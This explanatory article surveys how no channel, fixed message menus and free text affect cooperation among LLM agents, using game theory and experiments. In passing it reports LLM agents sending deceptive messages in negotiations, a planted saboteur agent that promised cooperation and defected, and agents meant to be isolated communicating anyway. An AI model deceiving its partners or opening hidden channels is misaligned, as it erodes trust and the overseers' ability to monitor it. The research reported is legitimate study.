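# Communication channels between AI agents: how no channel, a fixed menu of messages and free text change cooperation

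## What are the three types of channel, and how is their effect measured?

A communication channel between AI agents is any means by which one agent can send messages to another before or between their actions. Most of the agents in recent work are LLM agents. These are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that choose actions in some environment and sometimes write messages to each other. The system's designer can give the agents no channel, a fixed menu or free text. With a fixed menu, the sender picks from a short list of messages that the designer wrote in advance. With free text, agents write whatever they like in ordinary language, sometimes with a limit on length.

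Economists have compared the same arrangements in laboratory experiments with human subjects. In *Communication in laboratory experiments*, Brandts, Cooper and Rott (2019) surveyed studies that compared free-form messages with more restricted ones. The main question in both fields is whether a richer channel produces more cooperation or whether a few well-chosen messages work just as well. A menu is much easier to analyse than prose, as Agranov points out in *Communication in Games*, but it also limits what participants can express.

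Working agent systems have used both fixed menus and free text. FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, standardized a library of "communicative acts" for software agents. Each message carries one act from this fixed menu, such as accept-proposal, reject-proposal or not-understood, but the body of the message is much more open. In a sample message in *ACL & Protocols*, one agent accepts a proposal for the sale of 50 boxes of plums at a price of 200, with the details in XML. *The Design of Communicative Act Libraries* (2010) argued that particular applications need more expressive acts than the generic ones. LLM agents mostly exchange prose. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) observe in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* that frameworks such as AutoGen run on messages between agents but have no mechanism for checking whether the messages are reliable. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol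 Specification* (version 0.2.1) lets agents from different vendors negotiate whether to exchange text, files or structured data, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* says the messages can include questions, answers, instructions and status updates.

### Three games

Experiments on channels mostly use small games, because a game specifies exactly what an agent gains and loses by cooperating. The messages are usually cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, aren't binding and don't change the payoffs. An agent can promise to cooperate and then defect without any penalty under the game's rules.

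In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, gave their agents these payoffs:

| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more in either column, yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would have had 3.

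In the four-player Stag Hunt that Madmoun and Lahlou used, each player hunts either stag or hare, and the stag escapes unless all four hunt it.

| Your payoff | All three others hunt stag | At least one other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Nobody gains by deserting a group in which everyone hunts stag, so the only reason to hunt hare is the fear that somebody else will. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice for a player who thinks it more than 30% likely that all three others will join. Games called "Stag Hunt" differ in how risky stag is, though. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) used a two-player version that pays 4 for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare together, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag and 0 for hunting stag alone. In that version, stag is the better choice only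 if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to join. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), the corresponding payoffs are 5, 1, 3 and 0, which lowers the threshold to one third.

The public goods game is roughly a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups, with a sliding scale in place of a yes or no. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version each of four players receives 20 tokens and puts some number of them, $c_i$, into a pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players share it equally, so player $i$ ends the round with

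$$(20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j.$$

A token in the pot costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the four players. For the extreme choices this gives:

| Your payoff | The others give nothing | The others give everything |
|---|---|---|
| You give nothing | 20 | 44 |
| You give all 20 | 8 | 32 |

An agent that keeps all its tokens earns 12 more than it would by contributing them all, whatever the others do. But if everyone in the group contributes everything, each agent earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if everyone contributes nothing. Other studies use slightly different numbers. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of five agents, which lowers the return on a contributed token to 0.32.

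### From silence to free text

Channel types differ in their message space, the set of all messages that the channel allows. Suppose two agents, A and B, play the Stag Hunt. With no channel, each reads the rules, guesses what the other will do and moves. With a fixed menu, the designer might offer the messages "I will hunt stag" and "I will hunt hare". Each agent picks the stag message, sees the other's pick and then moves. With free text, A might write that stag gives both of them the most and that it will keep hunting stag as long as B does. B might answer that it agrees, but that it went hungry last time and wants A to confirm. The fixed menu had no message for A's reason, the condition on A's promise or B's complaint.

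"No channel" means that the agents cannot send messages, though information may still pass between them. If they play several rounds and see each other's past moves, the moves can work as signals. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) describes an early case in which learning agents had one channel for formal proposals and another for open-ended symbols. When they had only the proposal channel and enough turns, they seemed to slowly learn to pass information through the proposals.

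Two other channels fall between the menu and free text, and both are easy to mistake for menus. Madmoun and Lahlou used a one-word channel, in which every agent broadcasts a single word before each move. The instructions state that the word can be anything, so an agent may say "stag", "together" or "revenge". This differs from a menu because the designer has written none of the messages.

The other is the number-only channel, which comes in two forms that share little besides the use of numbers. Buscemi and colleagues told their agents to send ten numbers of at most three digits each, with no explanation. The numbers had no meaning in advance, so the agents had to develop any code themselves. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, let people in a public goods game announce possible contributions and revise them immediately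 in response to what others announced. Those numbers have an obvious meaning, and the channel comes close to a menu with one entry for each possible contribution. Bochet and Putterman (2005) made the channel more like a menu by letting subjects select a ready-made promise to contribute a certain amount. *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (2015) tested binary messages, a larger set of numbers and unrestricted chat in the same game, which makes it useful for later comparisons.

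### How much a channel can carry

Richness is the number of different messages that a channel can carry, and bits put very different channels on one scale. A channel with $M$ possible messages carries at most

$$\log_2 M \text{ bits}$$

per message. A menu of two messages carries 1 bit. For free text, the units are tokens, the words and pieces of words from which a language model builds its output. If a message has $L$ tokens and each can be any of $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, there are $V^L$ possible messages, and the limit is

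$$\log_2 V^L = L \log_2 V \text{ bits}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 16.6 bits, so a message of 20 tokens carries at most about 332 bits. The table applies the same calculation to the channels above. Two of its inputs are assumptions: the 50,000 words, and that each announcement is a whole number from 0 to 10, the range of contributions in the experiment by Bochet and colleagues.

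| Channel | Possible messages | Most bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 1 (silence) | 0 |
| Menu of two messages | 2 | 1 |
| Announced contribution from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| One word out of 50,000 | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| Ten numbers from 0 to 999 | $10^{30}$ | 99.7 |
| 20 tokens out of 100,000 | $10^{100}$ | 332 |

Ten bare numbers have more than six times the capacity of one free word, although most people would find it far easier to reach an understanding with the word. Capacity depends only on how many distinguishable messages a channel allows. It doesn't reflect whether sender and receiver agree on what a message means, and a threat counts as much as a promise of the same length.

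These figures are also maximums, because a sender reaches $\log_2 M$ only by using all $M$ messages equally often, and real senders use some messages more than others. The usual measure of what a sender actually transmits is the Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the time that the sender chooses message $i$. An agent that picks "stag" from a menu of two nine times out of ten transmits about 0.47 bits per message, less than half of the 1-bit maximum. Free text falls even further below its maximum, since almost all sequences of 20 tokens are gibberish that no agent would write. For this reason, Buscemi and colleagues divide the entropy of their agents' numbers by its maximum. A value near 1 means that the numbers look random, and a lower value means that the agents favour some of them.

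### Three ways to measure cooperation

The individual cooperation rate is the share of all choices that are cooperative. The share of fully cooperating groups counts only those rounds in which every member cooperates. Payoff is what the average player earns. People tend to treat the three as interchangeable, and in the Stag Hunt especially they are nothing of the kind. Here are three groups of four with the same individual rate, under the payoffs of 10, 3 and 0 given earlier:

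| What the group does | Individual rate | Fully cooperating rounds | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every round three hunt stag and one hunts hare | 75% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Each player hunts stag 75% of the time, independently of the others | 75% | 32% | 3.9 |
| All four hunt stag in three rounds out of four, and all hunt hare in the fourth | 75% | 75% | 8.25 |

A group that never cooperated would earn 3 per player, so a group with a cooperation rate of 75% can do much worse than one that never cooperates.

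In real data too, the individual cooperation rate alone can make failed coordination look like moderate cooperation. El Mir and colleagues report all three measures for a four-player Stag Hunt with a one-word channel. Without a saboteur, agents chose stag 89% of the time, 77% of rounds were fully cooperative, and the mean payoff was 8.0. The researchers then planted one agent that always announced stag but hunted hare. The other agents still chose stag half the time, but no round could succeed, and they earned 1.5, half of what hare would have guaranteed them.

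In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one pair of players can score higher than another on one measure and lower on a different one. Two players who both cooperate in half of the rounds and both defect in the other half average 2 points per round. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points, although they never cooperate in the same round. The individual cooperation rate is 50% in both cases.

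In public goods games, the cooperation rate depends on what counts as cooperating. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero. In their groups without messages or a manager, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% while giving an average of 10 tokens out of 20, whereas Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more, an average of 12, but scored 96%. This rate also cannot rise once everyone gives something, even if a channel then doubles the amounts.

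When players can punish each other, a channel can raise contributions but lower payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a public goods game in which agents could pay to punish one another. With a one-word channel, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They argue that payoffs fell because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

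Averages can also hide what individual agents do over time. Lorè and colleagues point out that an average can stay at 50% even if every agent switches its action in every round, so they count how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. The choice of measure also tends to depend on the game. Agranov notes that most Stag Hunt studies with people report how often the players reach the efficient outcome, while most studies of the minimum effort game (where the least effort in the group limits what everyone earns) report average effort. If a channel looks weak in one game and strong in another, the different measures may explain part of the gap.

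### What else differs between studies

Studies with different channels usually differ in other ways too, and some of those differences matter at least as much as which messages the agents can send.

Coordination also depends on who may talk. Agranov recounts a 1989 experiment by Cooper and colleagues on the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome to coordinate on. Players coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both could announce an intended move and 95% when only one could. The available messages were the same in the one-way and two-way versions. If one laboratory had tested a one-way menu and another a two-way chat, readers could easily have attributed the difference to the type of message rather than to who could send one.

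The number and order of exchanges vary just as much. In the experiments of Lorè and colleagues, each agent writes one sentence before seeing the other's, so neither can reply. In those of Buscemi and colleagues, the second agent reads the first agent's message before writing its own. In the face-to-face condition of Bochet and colleagues, human subjects talked once, for five minutes, before ten rounds of play. A free-text channel without replies is in one respect more limited than a menu that players can use twice, because the menu lets them answer each other.

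Channels also differ in who can read the messages. Seyedin and colleagues tested no messages, public messages, private messages, and both together, with all messages written as free text. The average cooperation rate was 92% with public messages and 70% with private ones.

Repetition also matters because a broken promise has no later consequences in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game the other agent can remember it and retaliate. Buscemi and colleagues ran both kinds and told their agents in advance that the repeated games would last ten rounds. Lorè and colleagues also ran ten rounds but did not reveal the number. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that LLM agents with a free-text channel write longer messages in repeated games than in one-shot games.

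With LLM agents, opening a channel also changes the prompt, which makes the channel's effect harder to isolate. In Madmoun and Lahlou's talking condition, the prompt gives each agent the goal of sending a message that will help it coordinate with the others, and includes the question of which word would best convince them. The prompt for the silent condition contains no such hint, so the effect of the word can't be separated from the effects of the hint and the extra step of reasoning. Some experiments partly control for this. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions with unrelated dummy text in place of the partner's message, and Buscemi and colleagues fed the agents random numbers from a computer program. Both tested how much of the effect remains when agents read something that isn't a message from a partner.

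## Why would costless messages change behaviour, and how many are needed?

Cheap talk does not change any payoffs, so a message can change behaviour only by changing what the listener expects. Economists have long disagreed about how much this can achieve. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) disagree both with those who doubt that anyone would tell the truth when talk is free and with those who assume that players who can talk will reach an efficient outcome. Like most of this theory, their argument is about equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

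### Why players can always ignore messages

Farrell and Rabin start with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, thinks the two equally likely and has to give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

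Sally and Rayco both want her in the job that suits her, so in one equilibrium she tells the truth and Rayco acts on it. In another, Rayco ignores what she says and gives her the undemanding job, which is Rayco's better choice if she is equally likely to suit either one. Since her words have no effect, Sally may as well talk at random, and Rayco then loses nothing by ignoring her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

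That argument doesn't depend on Sally's payoffs, so every game with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, in which the players act as they could have without a channel. A larger message space doesn't remove this equilibrium, because a listener can ignore a random essay as easily as a random bit. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that in some games the players can do no better than babble. For instance, talk changes nobody's payoff when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

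Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in Sally's case, though. In theory, she could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco knew the code. Real people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin therefore assume that players share a rich language, in which speakers can always make their meaning clear and listeners only have to decide whether to believe it. LLM agents that exchange the word "stag" already share such a language. Babbling is a much more realistic outcome for the agents that Buscemi and colleagues restricted to bare numbers, because those agents had no such language.

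### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

No message space, however large, changes the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting pays more whatever the partner does, and an exchange of messages doesn't alter that. With $u$ for an agent's payoff, $a$ for the partner's action and $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the two messages,

$$u(\text{defect}, a) > u(\text{cooperate}, a) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every pair } (m_A, m_B).$$

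The messages don't enter into $u$ at all. Both agents therefore defect after every possible exchange, whether the channel allows two messages or $10^{100}$.

Farrell and Rabin explain the failure with two properties that a statement of intent can have. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will cooperate" has neither property here. A player whose partner believes the promise still earns more by defecting, and a player who plans to defect gets 5 points instead of 1 if the partner believes it.

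All of this assumes that the players care only about the payoffs in the table. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player does, which turns the game into something like a Stag Hunt. So if a channel raises cooperation between LLM agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents are either pursuing something besides their own payoff or failing to work out that defecting would give them a higher payoff.

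### How one bit can be enough in a Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt an agent's best move depends on what it expects the others to do, and a message can supply that expectation. In the four-player version that Madmoun and Lahlou used, stag is worth $10q$ on average, where $q$ is the probability that all three others hunt it, and hare is worth 3, which gives the threshold of 0.3. This sounds undemanding, but a single dropout spoils the hunt. If the agent thinks that each of the others will hunt stag with probability $p$, independently, then $q = p^3$ and it needs

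$$p \ge \sqrt[3]{0.3} \approx 0.67.$$

With the same payoffs, the requirement rises to 0.87 for each of the others in a group of ten and 0.99 in a group of a hundred. *The Stag Hunt*, a book on the game, also reports, without the arithmetic, that cooperation is harder to achieve in a hunt with many people than in a hunt with two.

Assuming independence is pessimistic if everyone hears the same public messages, because agents that have read the same words have a reason to react alike. If the three others were certain to act alike, the agent would need only 30% confidence in them.

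Now let each agent announce "stag" or "hare" before moving, which takes one bit. Suppose an agent begins by giving each of the others an even chance of hunting stag. Then $q$ is 0.125, stag is worth only 1.25 on average, and the agent hunts hare. Suppose also that every stag hunter announces stag and that a share $h$ of the hare hunters lie and announce it too. When another agent has announced stag, the probability that it will really hunt stag is, by Bayes' rule,

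$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5h} = \frac{1}{1+h}.$$

This probability stays above 0.67 as long as $h$ is below about 0.49. Three announcements of stag are therefore enough to change the agent's mind even if nearly half of all hare hunters lie. If all hare hunters lie, the probability returns to 0.5 and the agent has learned nothing. The decision depends on whether the probability is above a threshold, and one bit per agent can move it across, although a longer message might be harder to fake or more persuasive.

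The calculation is a benchmark for how an agent should choose. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) compares the choices of LLM agents in a Stag Hunt with this kind of cut-off, and cautions that an agent's choices can fit the cut-off without the agent holding any such probability internally.

Truthful announcements can be part of an equilibrium in which everyone announces stag, then hunts stag if all four have announced it and hare otherwise. An agent that announces hare, or announces stag but hunts hare, gets 3 instead of 10. But there is still an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the announcements and hunts hare. Talk can only help the agents reach the better of two outcomes that were already equilibria, which game theorists call equilibrium selection. Even so, one word per agent was enough to bring Madmoun and Lahlou's agents close to full cooperation.

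### Repeated games

Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a problem of equilibrium selection. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another. An agent might always defect, or it might play a trigger strategy, cooperating until the partner defects and defecting ever after. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per round, the expected totals are:

| Your expected total | The partner plays trigger | The partner always defects |
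|---|---|---|
| You play trigger | 30 | 9 |
| You always defect | 14 | 10 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to play trigger, and also for both to always defect. An agent choosing between these two strategies should expect to do better with trigger if it thinks its partner is at least 6% likely to play it too, so a message proposing trigger doesn't have to be very convincing.

The trigger equilibrium disappears if the chance of another round falls below 50%, because defecting once then yields a higher payoff than continuing to cooperate. It also disappears if both agents know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lorè and colleagues did not tell their agents how long the game would last, so talk could work in theory as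 well as in practice.

### Aumann's objection

Farrell's case for believing a message is strongest when it is both self-committing and self-signalling. If two colleagues want to eat together and one announces "I'm off to Eatery 2", she has no reason to say so unless she is going there, and once the other believes her she has every reason to go. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement to hunt stag can lack this protection. His game has these payoffs:

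| Your payoff | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 8 | 7 |

A player who intends to hunt hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 otherwise, so that player will say "I will hunt stag" just as an honest stag hunter would. The message is self-committing, because a player who expects the other to believe it does best by hunting stag. But it isn't self-signalling, because a player wants it to be believed whether or not it is true. The other player is also hard to persuade, since hare is so safe in this game that stag is worth the risk only for a player at least 87.5% sure that the other will hunt stag too.

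Farrell's 1988 answer, quoted in Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), is that the order of decisions matters. Aumann is right if a player chooses her move before deciding what to say. If she speaks first, the outcome is less clear, because she may reason that the listener has probably believed her, in which case hunting stag pays 9 and hunting hare pays 8. Charness adds that Aumann's view and the more hopeful one are both internally consistent, and that which one holds depends on what players believe about each other. Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic of Aumann's objection but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt stag together.

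Charness tested the question on students in Barcelona, using Aumann's payoffs and two less risky variants. One player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, and the other read it before choosing. Both players chose stag 86% of the time with the slip and 13% to 21% of the time without it. When senders had to choose their move before marking the slip, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction, as Farrell had suggested. Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma to check whether people were just keeping their word. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative.

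Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce a move and found more support for Aumann. According to the figures that Charness cites, subjects hunted stag 42% of the time in a game of Aumann's type, up from 19% without messages. Even after both had announced stag, they hunted it only 50% of the time. In another game, in which hare paid the same whatever the other player did, they hunted stag 96% of the time after the same announcements. The gap between Charness's 86% and this experiment's 42% is hard to interpret, because only one player spoke in his experiment. The gap between 50% and 96% is more informative, because the two games used the same channel and required similar confidence that the other player would hunt stag.

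The Stag Hunts in recent work with LLM agents differ in the same respect. In every game below, an agent that hunts stag without enough partners gets 0. Clark and colleagues' payoffs are in hundreds of points.

| Game | Joint stag | Hare against stag | Joint hare | Belief needed to hunt stag | Hare hunter's gain from a successful lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann type | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0.875 | 2 |
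| Clark and colleagues, constant hare | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Buscemi and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Lorè and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, four players | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.30 for all three others | 0 |

In the four-player game, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by deceiving them. El Mir and colleagues, who used the same payoffs, told each agent that its sole objective was to maximize its own score, which should exclude any wish to see the others fail. But indifference is a weak guarantee of honesty, because a hare hunter has no reason to tell the truth either, and an agent that wanted to beat the others would lure them into a payoff of 0. The four-player game is an easy case for cheap talk because the threshold is low and lying brings no reward. Success there doesn't guarantee success in the two-player games where a player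 can gain by lying.

Aumann's problem also affects promises in repeated games. With a 90% chance of another round, a constant defector earns 14 against a partner who plays the trigger strategy and 10 against another defector, so it too would like its partner to adopt the trigger strategy. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms that propose to restrict their output, but they doubt such talk is harmless, because experiments and common sense suggest it helps firms collude.

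### How large a menu does theory require?

Wolitzky gives a general upper limit on the number of messages a single sender needs, which is one for each response the listener might make, counting random mixtures of actions as separate responses. If two messages lead the listener to do the same thing, the designer can merge them without changing anyone's incentives. In many settings, one message per action is enough. By that count, a menu needs two entries to recommend stag or hare and 21 to recommend a contribution of 0 to 20 tokens.

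When more than one agent can talk, the number of turns can matter more than the number of messages. In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to meet but prefer different places, two opposing announcements don't settle where to go. Farrell and Rabin describe a solution that needs only one bit from each player. Both say "odd" or "even" at the same time, then go to one place if the words match and the other if they differ, which is like tossing a fair coin. Farrell and Rabin doubt that real couples would do this, and expect each partner to argue for their favourite place. But they cite a 1994 result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect to do at least as well as in the equilibrium the other likes best, because a player can always give in.

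A menu can be better for the listener than free text because it leaves some messages out. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks needs doing, and Rayco can hire her for either task or, at higher pay, as a manager who decides. If the language contains only "task 1" and "task 2", there is an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task, which gives her 2 and Rayco 5. In ordinary English she can refuse to answer until Rayco makes her a manager, and then each of them gets 3. Farrell and Rabin think she would refuse. Rayco would be better off with a menu that had no way to say "no comment", although babbling would still be possible.

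### Messages about facts

Agents also tell each other facts, and the number of useful messages then depends on how closely their interests agree. Suppose agent A knows the budget a job needs, $\theta$, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and agent B sets the budget. B wants the budget to be exactly $\theta$, while A wants $\theta + b$, where the bias $b$ is 1/20. Each loses the square of the difference between the budget it wants and the budget B sets. This is a simple case of the model introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

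A cannot credibly report $\theta$ exactly, because if B believed the reports, A would add 0.05 to each one, and if B then subtracted 0.05, A would add 0.10. A can still credibly report a range, because claiming the next range up would often give it a larger budget than it wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that A's message in equilibrium always amounts to naming the interval that contains $\theta$. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

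B's best budget for an interval is its midpoint. At a cut-off $\theta_n$ between two intervals, A must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its preferred budget $\theta_n + b$ has to lie halfway between them:

$$\theta_n + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2} + \frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\theta_{n+1} - \theta_n = (\theta_n - \theta_{n-1}) + 4b.$$

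Each interval is therefore $4b = 0.2$ longer than the one below it. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length $x$, then $x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1$, so $x = 2/15$ and the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would require $4x + 1.2 = 1$, which makes $x$ negative, so at most three messages can be informative, however many the channel allows.

| A's message | Budget the job needs | Budget B sets |
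|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

These three messages carry about 1.4 bits on average. A menu of two, with the cut-off at 0.4, removes 72% of the loss that B would expect with no message, and the third message raises this only to 81%. Messages can convey more detail when the bias is smaller. Seven messages can be informative at $b = 0.01$, but none can at 0.25 or above. *Strategic Compression and Transmission of Information* (2015) points out that conventional information theory doesn't deal with this problem, because it assumes that the sender and the receiver have the same objective.

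Equilibria with two intervals and with none are also possible. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* considers a small chance that the sender simply tells the truth and the receiver simply believes it. Wolitzky explains that this favours the three-message equilibrium in an example like the one above, provided that larger needs never lead to lower reports and higher reports never lead to smaller budgets.

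The limit of three messages also depends on the sender having only one quantity to exaggerate. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants a sale whatever they are worth. The buyer learns nothing from praise for either product, however long, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Saying which is better takes one bit, raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and leaves the buyer better off too.

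### What the theory leaves out

The players in these models understand the game perfectly, and in equilibrium they know how to interpret every message. An LLM agent may not have noticed that when everyone hunts stag, nobody gains by switching. Another agent can announce its plan with the single word "stag", but with a sentence it can also explain why the plan is safe. If the listener hadn't worked that out, the explanation could change its choice even though the game and the other agent's plan are the same.

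The standard models also assume that speakers don't mind breaking their word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* drops this assumption, and there is good evidence that people do mind. In *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) ran a game in which some players always earned more by defecting, while others wanted to cooperate if their partner did. Promising to cooperate was free. About half of the players who gained by defecting declined to make a false promise, so the promises carried information. The cooperative players earned 30.8 on average, slightly more than the maximum of 30 that standard theory predicts for them. The only promise available was one fixed sentence, so people can feel committed without free text. A promise in the speaker's own words might create a stronger commitment, but this experiment did not test that.

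LLM agents may have a similar tendency. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), they negotiated in free text during a board game of conquest, where nothing enforced an agreement. The agents kept about 70% of their agreements and human players kept about 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agents also sent deceptive messages in a fifth of their negotiations. Keeping an agreement was sometimes in their interest anyway, so we can't tell from the 70% how much the promise itself influenced them.

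Real agents can also misunderstand each other. An agent that broadcasts "together" might mean that everyone should hunt stag or that it will go along with whatever the others choose, and a listener who guesses wrong gets 0. If the channel allows replies in free text, the listener can ask which one the sender meant. FIPA's menu includes a not-understood message, but an agent sends it only if it realizes that it hasn't understood. A longer first message could have prevented the confusion.

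## What do agents achieve with no channel?

Agents that cannot send messages still have ways to predict each other. They may find the same option obvious, remember what a partner did in earlier rounds, or know that the partner is similar to them. If that is enough for cooperation, even a rich channel adds little, so the value of communication depends on how well agents do without it in the same game. Removing the official channel doesn't guarantee that agents won't communicate. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages anyway.

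### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can often coordinate without talking. If two people win a prize only when both choose heads or both choose tails, most choose heads. Nothing in the payoffs favours heads, but it stands out, and each player expects the other to notice this. Such an option is called a focal point. Players who ignored the names of the options would have to guess, and would match $1/n$ of the time with $n$ options.

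In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 LLMs and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of the task accepted any valid answer, another rewarded subjects for matching a partner's answer, and a third rewarded them for giving a different one. The table gives the share of pairs whose answers matched.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
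|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one LLM | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different LLMs | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Much of the LLMs' success at matching needs no strategy, because copies of a model agree 58% of the time even when they aren't trying to match. But they also adapt when they have to match, choosing the number 1 in 78.8% of their answers, compared with 5.8% when any number would do.

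The same similarity hurts agents that need to do different things, such as two agents dividing up a list of tasks. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched its own copy 93% of the time even when it was rewarded for differing. A message such as "I'll take the first task" could solve the problem if only one agent sends it. If both copies send a message at once, they may well claim the same task.

Focal points are less useful in the games that most studies of channels use. In a Stag Hunt, both options stand out, stag for having the highest possible payoff and hare for being safe. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation is the obvious target for both players, but each still gains by defecting.

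### One-shot games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *CoopEval*, in which LLM agents play four social dilemmas, games where individual gain conflicts with the common good. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each agent to maximize its own points and ran every possible match-up.

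The games include a three-player public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2, so a seller earns more by undercutting the other by one. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns. The researchers also ran a Stag Hunt as a check.

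They then added one of several mechanisms to each game. The table shows the agents' average payoffs, rescaled so that agents earn 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the unscaled Stag Hunt payoff, which is 5 when both players always hunt stag.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average of the four | Stag Hunt payoff |
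|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 4.79 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 4.96 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 4.33 |

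With no mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time, and even it kept its money in about 80% of cases in the public goods game. Because GPT-4o starts from a much higher baseline than GPT-5.2, a channel has less room to improve its cooperation, so the measured effect of a channel depends partly on the model tested.

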